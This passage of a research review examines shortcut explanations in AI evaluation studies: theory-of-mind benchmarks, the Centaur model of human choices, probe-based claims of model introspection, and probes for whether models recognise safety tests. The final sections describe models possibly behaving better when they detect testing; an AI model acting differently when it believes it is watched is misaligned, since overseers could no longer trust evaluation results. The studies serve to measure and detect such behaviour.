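There are signs of shortcuts, though. The same program generated the four-level questions and much of the training data. On another benchmark, ExploreToM, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.0% on bare story outlines but 78.0% on versions rewritten as natural prose. The outlines may also be easy to guess from, since the smallest Qwen model scored 60.5% on them before fine-tuning, higher than all four larger models. Still, fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 54.7% to 80.9% on ToMi, a benchmark that wasn't in the training data, so what it learned helped with similar stories.

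### Handing the bookkeeping to a planner

To follow a long story, a solver has to track who is where, what has moved and who heard what. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much GPT-4o's scores improve when a program does this tracking.

GPT-4o first translated each story into an automated-planning language, giving the starting situation and a list of actions. A program then carried out the actions in order, skipped any that were impossible, and recorded the situation after each step. Finally, GPT-4o answered the question using this record. In an intermediate version, GPT-4o received the formal list of actions but not the program's record.

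| Benchmark | GPT-4o reasoning by itself (%) | With the list of events (%) | With the program's record (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 82.5 |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 |
| FanToM | 45.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 87.5 |

(Yi and colleagues also give 78.5% for FanToM with the program's record.)

Turning the story into a list of events produced 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA, 38 of the 47 on MuMa-ToM and 29 of the 35 on FanToM. The program's record added another 5 to 11 points. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they parse stories and track state unreliably, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

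That conclusion depends on what counts as state tracking. The program records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. This is much of what a solver needs to work out a false belief, so the program does part of what the test is meant to measure. A sharper control would let a fixed rule answer from a record of objects and places alone. GPT-4o also still had some reasoning to do. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of its remaining errors on MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM and found that in 27 the record was correct but GPT-4o reasoned wrongly about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise.

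The averages also don't show that the program helped GPT-4o much more with questions about goals than with questions about beliefs. MMToM-QA describes one person's actions around a house and asks what the person believes or is trying to do. The program raised GPT-4o's score from 85.3% to 91.0% on the belief questions and from 43.5% to 85.7% on the goal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, scored 93.3% on the belief questions without the program and 92.7% with it.

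On MuMa-ToM, where several characters act and talk, the program helped much more with beliefs. GPT-4o's score on belief questions rose from 57.8% to 88.7%, and Claude's from 66.7% to 95.6%. The planner therefore accounts for much of the difficulty of belief questions on MuMa-ToM but little of it on the other benchmark.

### Language statistics as a baseline for people

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the baseline and people as the system under test, reversing the usual comparison. If people answer false-belief questions just by following patterns in language, a model trained to predict text should be able to account for their answers, and knowing whether the character saw the object move should add nothing to the explanation.

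The researchers used 12 scenarios in which one character moves an object from one place to another while a second character is present or away. Every story mentioned each place twice, and they varied which one came first and which came last, so counting mentions or repeating the latest place wouldn't help. They gave the stories to 41 open models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places.

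Fourteen of the 41 models shifted reliably towards the right place depending on whether the character had been present. The best model scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%; guessing would give 50%. In an earlier experiment with the same stories, 613 people answered one question each, and about 82.7% were right.

None of the models fully accounted for the human answers. Even after Trott and colleagues controlled for a model's probabilities, whether the character had been present still helped to predict what people said. However, language patterns could account for a smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", and the size of this effect in people was well within the range for models.

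So far, this is evidence that people use something beyond the patterns these models had learned. The largest models in the main analysis had about 32 billion parameters, and accuracy rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in size, so larger models might come closer. The result doesn't show whether the 14 sensitive models relied on shortcuts. Even a perfect match between a model's answers and people's wouldn't show that people rely on shortcuts, because the model might have learned to track beliefs.

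### Separating belief from reality inside a model

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked directly for the mechanism behind this separation, mostly in open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A typical item states that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The model then completes a sentence about either the cup's actual colour or the colour Anna thinks it is.

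Both colours appear in every such item, in random order. A model that copies a colour at random is right half the time, and a model that always repeats the last colour does well in one order and badly in the other. On related items about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the story mentioned one colour but only 28% when it mentioned two.

Steele and colleagues then searched the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, for small components that controlled the answer. One held the cup's colour. Copying it from a story with a red cup into a story with a blue one changed the answer to red. The same component controlled answers about both beliefs and reality, so it didn't mark the colour as something Anna believed.

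A different component, at the end of the question, selected which of the two colours the model gave. When the researchers copied this component from a story about another object in a third colour, the model switched every time from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and never gave the third colour. A separate component switched the answer back to the real colour.

Copying can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so Steele and colleagues also removed the selecting component during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing the component for reality questions cut accuracy on those questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random component of the same size, or the selecting component for the wrong position, barely changed accuracy.

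They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, on one of the Qwen models. Using the activations at the colour word, it classified perfectly whether the word came from the belief or the reality sentence. Yet the component that controlled the answer there did not distinguish the two. A probe can find information that the model isn't using at that point, so the removal test is stronger evidence.

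These results make it unlikely that the models answered such questions by copying the last colour. They show less about theory of mind, because the story states Anna's belief outright, and a model could answer by finding the sentence that contains "believes". In a companion paper, the same researchers report a similar mechanism for fiction and counterfactuals, so it may not be specific to reasoning about minds. The models also only had to name a colour, not predict what anyone would do. One secondary check of the copying method failed on the Qwen models.

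Another set of items required the model to infer a character's belief. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. This shows that the model used what Carol saw. But the removal test covered only stated beliefs, so it can't show how the model made the inference.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the items about Carol, but those items are much simpler than Ullman's altered stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored poorly on the altered stories, but the versions tested were released in 2022 and 2023, so their scores can't show how the far stronger models of 2026 would do. Ullman expected this problem and compared testing language models to the punishment of the Danaides, who had to fill a leaking basin, because a new system arrives by the time anyone has finished testing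 the last one.

Running his stories on a current model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they have been public since 2023 and may be in the model's training data. A better test would use new alterations that reverse the right answer in unfamiliar ways and would give the same stories to people.

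## Centaur and the removal of task instructions

The models in Trott and colleagues' study had learned from general text, and none fully accounted for people's answers about false beliefs. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, directly on the choices people make in psychological experiments. They called the result Centaur.

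Centaur's training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions followed by a description of every trial in words. The person's choices are in double angle brackets, and Centaur learned to predict only these choices.

### What Binz and colleagues claimed

To score a model, the researchers took the probability p that it gave to each choice a person actually made, and averaged −ln p over all the choices. Lower scores are better. Guessing evenly between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a choice that the model gave a 1% chance scores 4.6.

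| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that gave the actual choice a 64% probability every time would score 0.44. The equivalent probability is 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama.

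The cognitive models came from a set of 14 that psychologists already used, including several models of learning from reward and one based on prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments they covered. Binz and colleagues fitted each model with one set of parameters for everybody because they wanted to predict the behavior of new people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, 2025) point out that this puts the older models at a disadvantage, since psychologists usually fit them to each person separately.

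The other rows test generalisation. For the new cover story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of an experiment in the training data. The changed task added a third option to a familiar two-option choice. The logic questions were based on a law school admission test, and Psych-101 had no experiments on logical reasoning.

Binz and colleagues called Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, they had claimed in their 2024 preprint that it was the first true unified model of human cognition. In the published version, they treat a unified theory as the next step.

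### Removing or replacing the instructions

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that Centaur was mostly extending patterns in people's earlier choices. When they removed the task but kept those choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models. In other experiments, it did poorly when they removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, thought Centaur might have worked out the missing instructions from what was left, so they removed more. They used the four tasks where Centaur's lead over the cognitive models had been largest. In one, the gardening task, people see trees that differ in how leafy and branchy they are, and learn which kinds grow best in each of two gardens.

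They altered the transcripts in three ways. The first version removed the instructions but kept the description of every trial. The second kept only the bracketed choices. The third kept the description of every trial but replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J after every opening bracket, whatever came before or after it.

Liu and Ding reasoned that if a model understood the task, its performance in the first two versions should fall to about chance, below that of the cognitive models. In the third version, it should always answer J and so fit the human choices badly. A model that extends patterns in past choices could still perform about as well as before.

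Centaur did worse in all three versions than with the original transcripts, on every task. But without the instructions, or with the false ones, it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and Llama on two. With only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, but the study measured how well it predicted people's choices, good or bad.)

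Beating the cognitive models turns out to be a poor standard for this test. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran Centaur on the same four tasks, among others, with their own alterations:

| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Centaur, full transcript | No instructions | Contents masked | Choice history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
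| Multiple-cue judgement | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Multitask reinforcement learning | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Spatially correlated bandit | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 |

In the gardening task, the cognitive model scored 0.91, much worse than a solver that gave both options 50% on every trial. The fact that Centaur still beats this model when Centaur isn't given the instructions is therefore no sign of a shortcut. The low baseline also weakens the original claim, because over half of Centaur's 0.42 lead on this task is the gap between the cognitive model and guessing at 50%. Liu and Ding chose the tasks where Centaur's lead was largest, so they probably also chose ones where the cognitive models were unusually weak.

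The false instruction has a different problem, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant does, not to obey the text. If a transcript tells the participant to press J and then shows them pressing other keys, it is sensible to conclude that they aren't following the instruction. In the multiple-cue task, people answered with numbers, so J wasn't a possible answer. Centaur didn't switch to J, but a good predictor might not have either, whether or not it understood the instruction.

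### What the rest of the transcript gives away

Removing the instructions has a similar weakness. Each trial in the gardening task still includes how leafy and branchy the tree was, which garden it was for, what the person pressed, how many points they got, and how many they would have got by planting it. Anyone who read a page of these trials could work out the task. Centaur could therefore have succeeded without instructions by understanding the task, or by copying habits such as pressing the same key twice.

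Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the choices and layout of each trial but removing what the participant saw and was told. Oh and Gobet did this by replacing the details with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" (the "contents masked" column). A model that only extends past choices should do about as well as before, while one that had worked out the task from the trials should lose most of its advantage.

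In the gardening task, Centaur scored 0.49 with or without the instructions, but its score worsened to 0.69, the same as guessing, when the contents were masked. Its predictions therefore depended on the descriptions of the trials and not on the choices alone. On the spatially correlated bandit, however, where people choose among 30 options, Centaur kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing with the contents masked, and about half with only the choice history.

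Oh and Gobet also tested eight smaller models, which they had trained on Psych-101, on 27 experiments. They measured R, the share of each model's advantage over guessing that remained after they removed or masked parts of the prompt. R corrects for chance in the same way as the scores for visual benchmarks answered without images. A negative R means that a model did worse than guessing. R averaged 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 with the contents masked and −0.26 with only the choice history. They conclude that neither the choice history nor the layout is enough to preserve the models' advantage.

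The averages overstate this. Oh and Gobet's scores for Centaur itself give a mean R of −0.23 with the contents masked, but a median of about 0.47. The mean is low because Centaur did far worse than guessing in five experiments. In one, it scored 2.07, where guessing scores 0.69. (Oh and Gobet note that dividing by a small advantage exaggerates the result for this experiment.) A model that only lacked information could still guess, so the masked text must have led Centaur to make confident mistakes. In a typical experiment, Centaur kept nearly half of its advantage without being given what the participant had seen. In a card game where people repeatedly decide whether to turn over another card, it kept about 85%.

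These scores also can't show how well a solver could do with the choices alone, because Centaur learned from full transcripts and may handle masked ones badly. A tuned heuristic would measure this better. Researchers could train a second model on only the choices and compare its scores with Centaur's.

Whether such success counts as a shortcut depends on the claim, as it did when models inferred a missing exam question. People do repeat themselves, so a model of human behaviour ought to use that repetition. Relying on it becomes a shortcut when researchers take the predictions as evidence that the model understands the task.

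None of this settles whether Centaur uses the instructions. A better test would give two groups of people the same trials but different goals, such as planting the trees that grow best or those that grow worst. A model that uses the instructions should predict the difference between the groups, especially in the first few trials, when it has few earlier choices to predict from.

Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings but had no response before publication. The team's generalisation tests are a partial answer. Testing new participants adds little, because they share the old ones' habits, and the magic carpet version changed the story but not the structure of the choices. But with the contents masked, Centaur did worse than guessing on all three versions of the spaceship task that Oh and Gobet tried, so past choices alone probably don't explain its success on that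 task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof" but hadn't refuted the wider programme.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

In most of these tests, Centaur is given everything a person has done so far and predicts one more choice. Namazova and colleagues show that a simple rule can be enough for this. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 trials, and then the other one does. A rule that usually repeats the last choice will predict a person's choices fairly well, because people switch machines only occasionally. But when the rule plays the game by itself, the payouts don't affect when it switches.

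Centaur played a reversal-learning game using its own earlier choices. It had predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played the game, it adapted less clearly to the reversal, and in some runs it never adapted at all. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not from people.

Namazova and colleagues had human data for a second game, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. They found that Centaur didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on the task and reported that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, and similar average earnings can come from different patterns of play, but the findings on exploration are harder to reconcile.

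On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, it made many more errors than people when the sorting rule changed.

### Prediction and explanation

A model could pass all these tests and still not explain how people choose. A psychological theory proposes a process, such as weighing up the evidence or following a rule of thumb, and predicts what would happen if part of it changed. Pirolli argues that Centaur is moving away from such theories, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that Centaur only ever does one task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than 160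 different ones.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms. Binz and colleagues do have some evidence from inside the model, because Centaur's activations predicted participants' brain activity during variants of the spaceship task better than Llama's did. But as with the probe in Steele and colleagues' study, information that researchers can read from a model's activations isn't necessarily what produces its answers.

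Prediction can still help researchers find an explanation, as in an example from Binz and colleagues. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule was missing something predictable. The researchers examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, and found that in each the person had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7 and, unlike Centaur, can be written in one line.

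This use of Centaur requires its predictions to depend on what people saw, though it needn't think like a person. Otherwise the gap between Centaur and a rule might only reflect people's habit of repeating themselves. Centaur seems to meet this requirement here, because Oh and Gobet found that masking the ratings raised its score from 0.06 to 0.74 (lower is better), slightly worse than guessing. They suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and so how much a theory still has to explain.

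*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can also hold for people. Its experiment was a close variant of the product task, with no feedback and no connection between trials, and it recommends turning to human participants as experiments get further from Centaur's training data. Oh and Gobet's results support this recommendation. All 14 models they trained on Psych-101 predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best untrained model did, but only three beat it on 18 new experiments.

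## Introspection and test recognition inferred from a model's activations

Binz and colleagues supported their claims about Centaur partly with its activations. Researchers also use activations to argue that language models can observe their own internal states, and that they recognise when someone is testing them. Test recognition matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use.

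### Probes and control tasks

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a list of activations for every word, often several thousand numbers long. Researchers train a probe, such as the one Steele and colleagues used, on these lists. The most common kind, logistic regression, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

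P(label | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To probe for verbs, researchers collect activations for many words, mark which words are verbs, fit w and b to these examples, and test the probe on new words. The weights also define a direction, and the further a word's activations lie along w, the higher the probe scores the word as a verb.

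A high score may show that the model represents the property, but the probe may have done much of the work itself. If the activations identify each word, a flexible probe can memorise which words are verbs. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a *control task* to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model had no reason to represent labels that the researchers had just made up, so the probe could do well only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang then subtracted one score from the other:

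selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, the 97% is weak evidence about the model. Scores of 96% and 70% from a simpler probe would be better evidence, despite the lower accuracy on the real labels.

A control task can't detect a probe that has learned the wrong property. If all the verbs in the examples were short words, a probe for word length would look like a probe for verbs and could still have high selectivity. Most problems in research on introspection and test recognition are of this kind.

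### Labels derived from a model's own states

In biofeedback, people see live readings of their own bodily signals and learn to control them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Language models are capable of metacognitive monitoring and control of their internal activations*. They used sentences in which someone describes an action, such as telling a crying baby that they love or hate her. They trained a probe to tell ethical violations from other actions, scored each sentence by its position along the probe's direction, and split the sentences into two groups by score. In a fresh run, they showed the model some sentences labeled by group and asked it to predict the groups of others.

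The model did considerably better than chance. Because the groups came from the model's own activations, Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it could monitor those activations. They also ran a version that used principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most, instead of the ethics labels.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) objected in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that labels derived from a model's activations can still be predictable from the text. For example, a probe trained to detect ethical violations will put most violations in one group. The model could then learn from the examples to sort sentences by whether the action was wrong, as in any other classification task.

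To test this, they shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe. The new probe still gave every sentence a position along a direction, but the groups no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most frequent answer. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

For the principal components, their baseline was a linear probe with no access to the model's processing. They trained it on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each word before doing anything else. They averaged these over the sentence, so the probe didn't even have the word order. Given as many examples as the model, the probe predicted the groups at least as well as the model did.

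That baseline removes the original support for the claim, because a solver with no access to the later layers does equally well. The result with shuffled labels is harder to interpret. A model might be able to observe the activations it uses without being able to report its position along an arbitrary direction, just as a person who can tell they are anxious can't report the average activity of a random set of neurons. The original set-up also gave the model fewer examples than there are activations in a layer, too few to determine an arbitrary direction. Singh and colleagues later ran the test with enough examples, on a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, and got the same result.

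They also express the requirement mathematically. Let t be the text, h(t) the activations it produces, and y(t) a label computed from those activations. Then

I(t; y(t)) ≤ I(t; h(t)) ≤ H(t)

where I is the information that one thing carries about another and H(t) is all the information in the text. The activations can't contain anything about the text that the text itself lacks. Singh and colleagues therefore say that a task tests *privileged access*, meaning access that an outsider doesn't have, only if the text carries little information about the label and the activations carry a lot.

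No task can literally meet this condition for a fixed model, because the text determines the activations and the activations determine the label, so both carry complete information about the label. The condition makes sense only as a statement about what someone could predict without running the model. No formula can calculate this, so researchers have to build the best predictor they can and measure how well it performs.

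Singh and colleagues did this for a second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), on conflicts between a model's knowledge and the information in its prompt. One prompt contains the statement that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, followed by a question about who made it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the model's activations represented the true and false answers, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the groups from 30 examples. The baselines received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no question and no sign of a conflict.

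| Solver | Llama 3 70B, true answer (%) | Llama 3 70B, false answer (%) | Gemma 3 27B, true answer (%) | Gemma 3 27B, false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Baseline given the subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Baseline given the true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |
| Always the most frequent group | 42 | 57 | 42 | 57 |

The baselines had far more examples than the models (450 prompts against 30), which is acceptable for a tuned heuristic, and their results show that the names partly predict the groups. For the false answers, neither model beat always giving the most frequent group. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because their 30 examples contained equal numbers from each group and so didn't show which was most common.

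### Concepts injected into the activations

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a design that avoids this problem. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated request, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In one case he added the pattern for writing in capital letters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept."

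The models detected injections only some of the time, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The prompt doesn't indicate whether Lindsey has injected anything, so a baseline given only the prompt can do no better than chance.

Lindsey concluded that models have some awareness of their internal states. Singh and colleagues accept that his design tests privileged access, but propose that a model might detect only that something is odd, not that anyone has altered its activations. In Lindsey's trials, the activations were odd exactly when he had altered them, so both explanations predict the same reports.

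Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt, in 18 different ways, that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi or Zurich. This makes the model's state unusual without directly altering its activations. A model that detects tampering shouldn't report an injection in this condition, but one that detects only oddness might. They tested 32 concepts, and used open models because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations.

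When Gemma-3-27B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, it reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt, but in only 10.9% of those with a real injection and in none of the ordinary trials. Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection in 32.9% of the obsessive-prompt trials and 35.8% of the real ones. Qwen2.5-72B provides little evidence either way because it almost always answered that nothing had happened. It reported an injection in 3.8% of the obsessive-prompt trials and none of the real ones.

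The two-answer test behind Gemma's rates was not quite fair. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi has no accurate answer if it must choose between "a thought was injected" and "nothing happened". Singh and colleagues therefore also ran a test that explained that the prompt might have been manipulated and offered that as a third answer. Gemma then did no better than guessing on either kind of manipulation. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected injections more clearly in the two-answer test, but they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart either.

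This favours the oddness explanation for these models, but less strongly than it seems to. The manipulation is written out in the prompt, so a solver could recognise those trials by reading, without observing its own states. A model that fails to do so may have misunderstood the task, and poor comprehension could hide an ability to introspect. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. Singh and colleagues point out that some prompts probably produce much the same activations as an injection, so even a model that could inspect its activations might be unable to tell them apart.

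Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can detect that something has happened but can't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word instead.

Nobody has ruled out a simpler explanation for Claude, which is that an injected concept may affect what the model writes, and the model may then notice its own odd wording. Researchers could test this by giving the same output to a second model and checking whether it detects the injection equally well. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found only one earlier study with such an independent observer, and that study examined a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words rather than injected concepts.

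*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) measured how often three models picked the position where a concept had been injected, then removed the internal components that mattered most. For the concepts the models detected best, removing ten components cut Qwen3-4B's success rate from 48.3% to 4.4% and Gemma-3-12B's from 83.7% to 14.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 69.3% to 55.4%, so its reports must depend on a more widely spread mechanism. A few components are responsible for many of the reports in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, but those components could be detecting either tampering or oddness.

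Singh and colleagues would not call a model introspective merely for passing their three-answer test. They reserve "introspection" for a process that represents the model's own states *as* its states. A simple rule that reported tampering whenever activations were unusually large would often be right without representing anything about itself. They suggest testing for such a rule with large activations that nobody has altered and with altered activations of normal size.

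They acknowledge that Ji-An, Lindsey and the others defined introspection by what a model can do and didn't claim this stronger kind. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how readers will interpret a phrase like "introspective awareness". The embedding baseline, however, undermines Ji-An and colleagues' result under either definition.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

An older control uses a second language model as the outsider. Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first model. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, so they concluded that it had access to information that wasn't in the behavioural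 data.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, thought that this comparison needed a closer match, ideally an outside model nearly identical to the one it predicts. Models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict another badly for reasons unrelated to introspection.

They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If model A can consult its own knowledge of language, then

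r(A's answers, A's probabilities) > r(A's answers, B's probabilities)

should hold even when model B is very similar to A, where r is the correlation across sentence pairs. Their closest matches were copies of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting points.

They found no such advantage. Models that assigned similar probabilities predicted each other better, but a model's answers didn't match its own probabilities any better than this similarity would predict, and if anything matched slightly worse. The models got most of the grammar questions right by both methods, so they weren't simply failing to understand the questions. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

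Song and colleagues got the same result when models chose between two next words, in four sets of 1,000 items. Two of these sets used nonsense sentences or random words, so that models wouldn't agree just because they all knew the right answer.

The models are much more closely matched than in Binder and colleagues' study, but the questions test introspection less directly. Song and colleagues asked which sentence was better English, not which one the model would be more likely to write. A model could answer using information about grammar in its training data, without using its own probabilities. The two results don't contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained the model to answer explicit questions about its own behaviour, while Song and colleagues tested for an ability that emerges without such training.

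Binder and colleagues mention a modest explanation for even their positive result. A model could privately work out its response to the prompt and then report the second character. This counts as privileged access, because an outsider couldn't do it without a copy of the model, but it needn't involve observing internal states.

Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues to be the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo or refrigerator to pick. The researchers randomly set how much weight each person gave to five features. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how much weight they had given each feature.

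The models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the baseline, the same two models without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a refrigerator couldn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those were in another conversation. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for people that training hadn't covered.

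Plunkett and colleagues note that the fine-tuning may have stored facts about the models' preferences, which the models later recalled. This would be a kind of self-knowledge, but it would not involve observing a decision as it happens. An outsider could also estimate the weights by watching the models make many choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

### Test format and test context

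Research on test recognition relies heavily on probes, typically trained to separate benchmark questions from everyday chatbot requests. Researchers take high accuracy as a sign that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But benchmark questions also differ in format, with numbered problems or four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of a prompt's purpose and format by varying them independently.

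She took benchmark questions from three well-known tests and everyday requests from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. For tests in a conversational format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark. For everyday requests in a test format, she had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. Benchmark questions tend to be longer than chat requests, so she chose ShareGPT requests with a similar spread of lengths.

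She then trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests. The other learned from all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer gave away the answer. This table gives the share of each kind that the probes labelled as tests:

| Probe | Benchmark questions (%) | Conversational test prompts (%) | Everyday requests (%) | Everyday requests in test format (%) |
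|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two kinds | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Trained on all four | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe labelled almost everything in a test format as a test, and it labelled nothing else as one. Rewriting the everyday requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, barely changed how the probe labelled them. At first the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, but DeepSeek had filled in some of the answers. When Devbunova removed these, the share rose to about 94%.

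This is good evidence that the standard probe detects format. Whether that is a mistake depends on the claim. A model receives only the text, and a four-option question usually comes from a test. A person would probably call the rewritten requests test questions too. The 94.5% is an error only because the label records where the request came from, which the text does not directly show.

This makes the second probe's success more puzzling. It labelled every MuTual prompt correctly, though each was the opening line of a dialogue and not obviously part of a test. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned to recognise a prompt's context, but it may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. All the everyday requests came from ShareGPT and all the conversational test prompts from MuTual, so the topics or style of each collection could have given away the label. So could length, because the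 MuTual lines were shorter than the other prompts.

Another of her results supports this suspicion. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. This would be expected if the probes had learned to recognise four particular benchmarks, since a probe that had learned what tests have in common should have caught at least some of the prompts. However, an earlier study found that probes consistently labelled safety benchmarks as tests.

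Devbunova acknowledges that she used a single model and only linear probes, and that some of her prompts were stand-ins. She doesn't claim that models can't recognise tests. A stronger experiment would use several datasets for each of the four kinds of prompt and evaluate the probe only on datasets left out of its training.

### The same prompts with more models

Three months later, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used her prompts with many more models. It measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a solver gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen everyday prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

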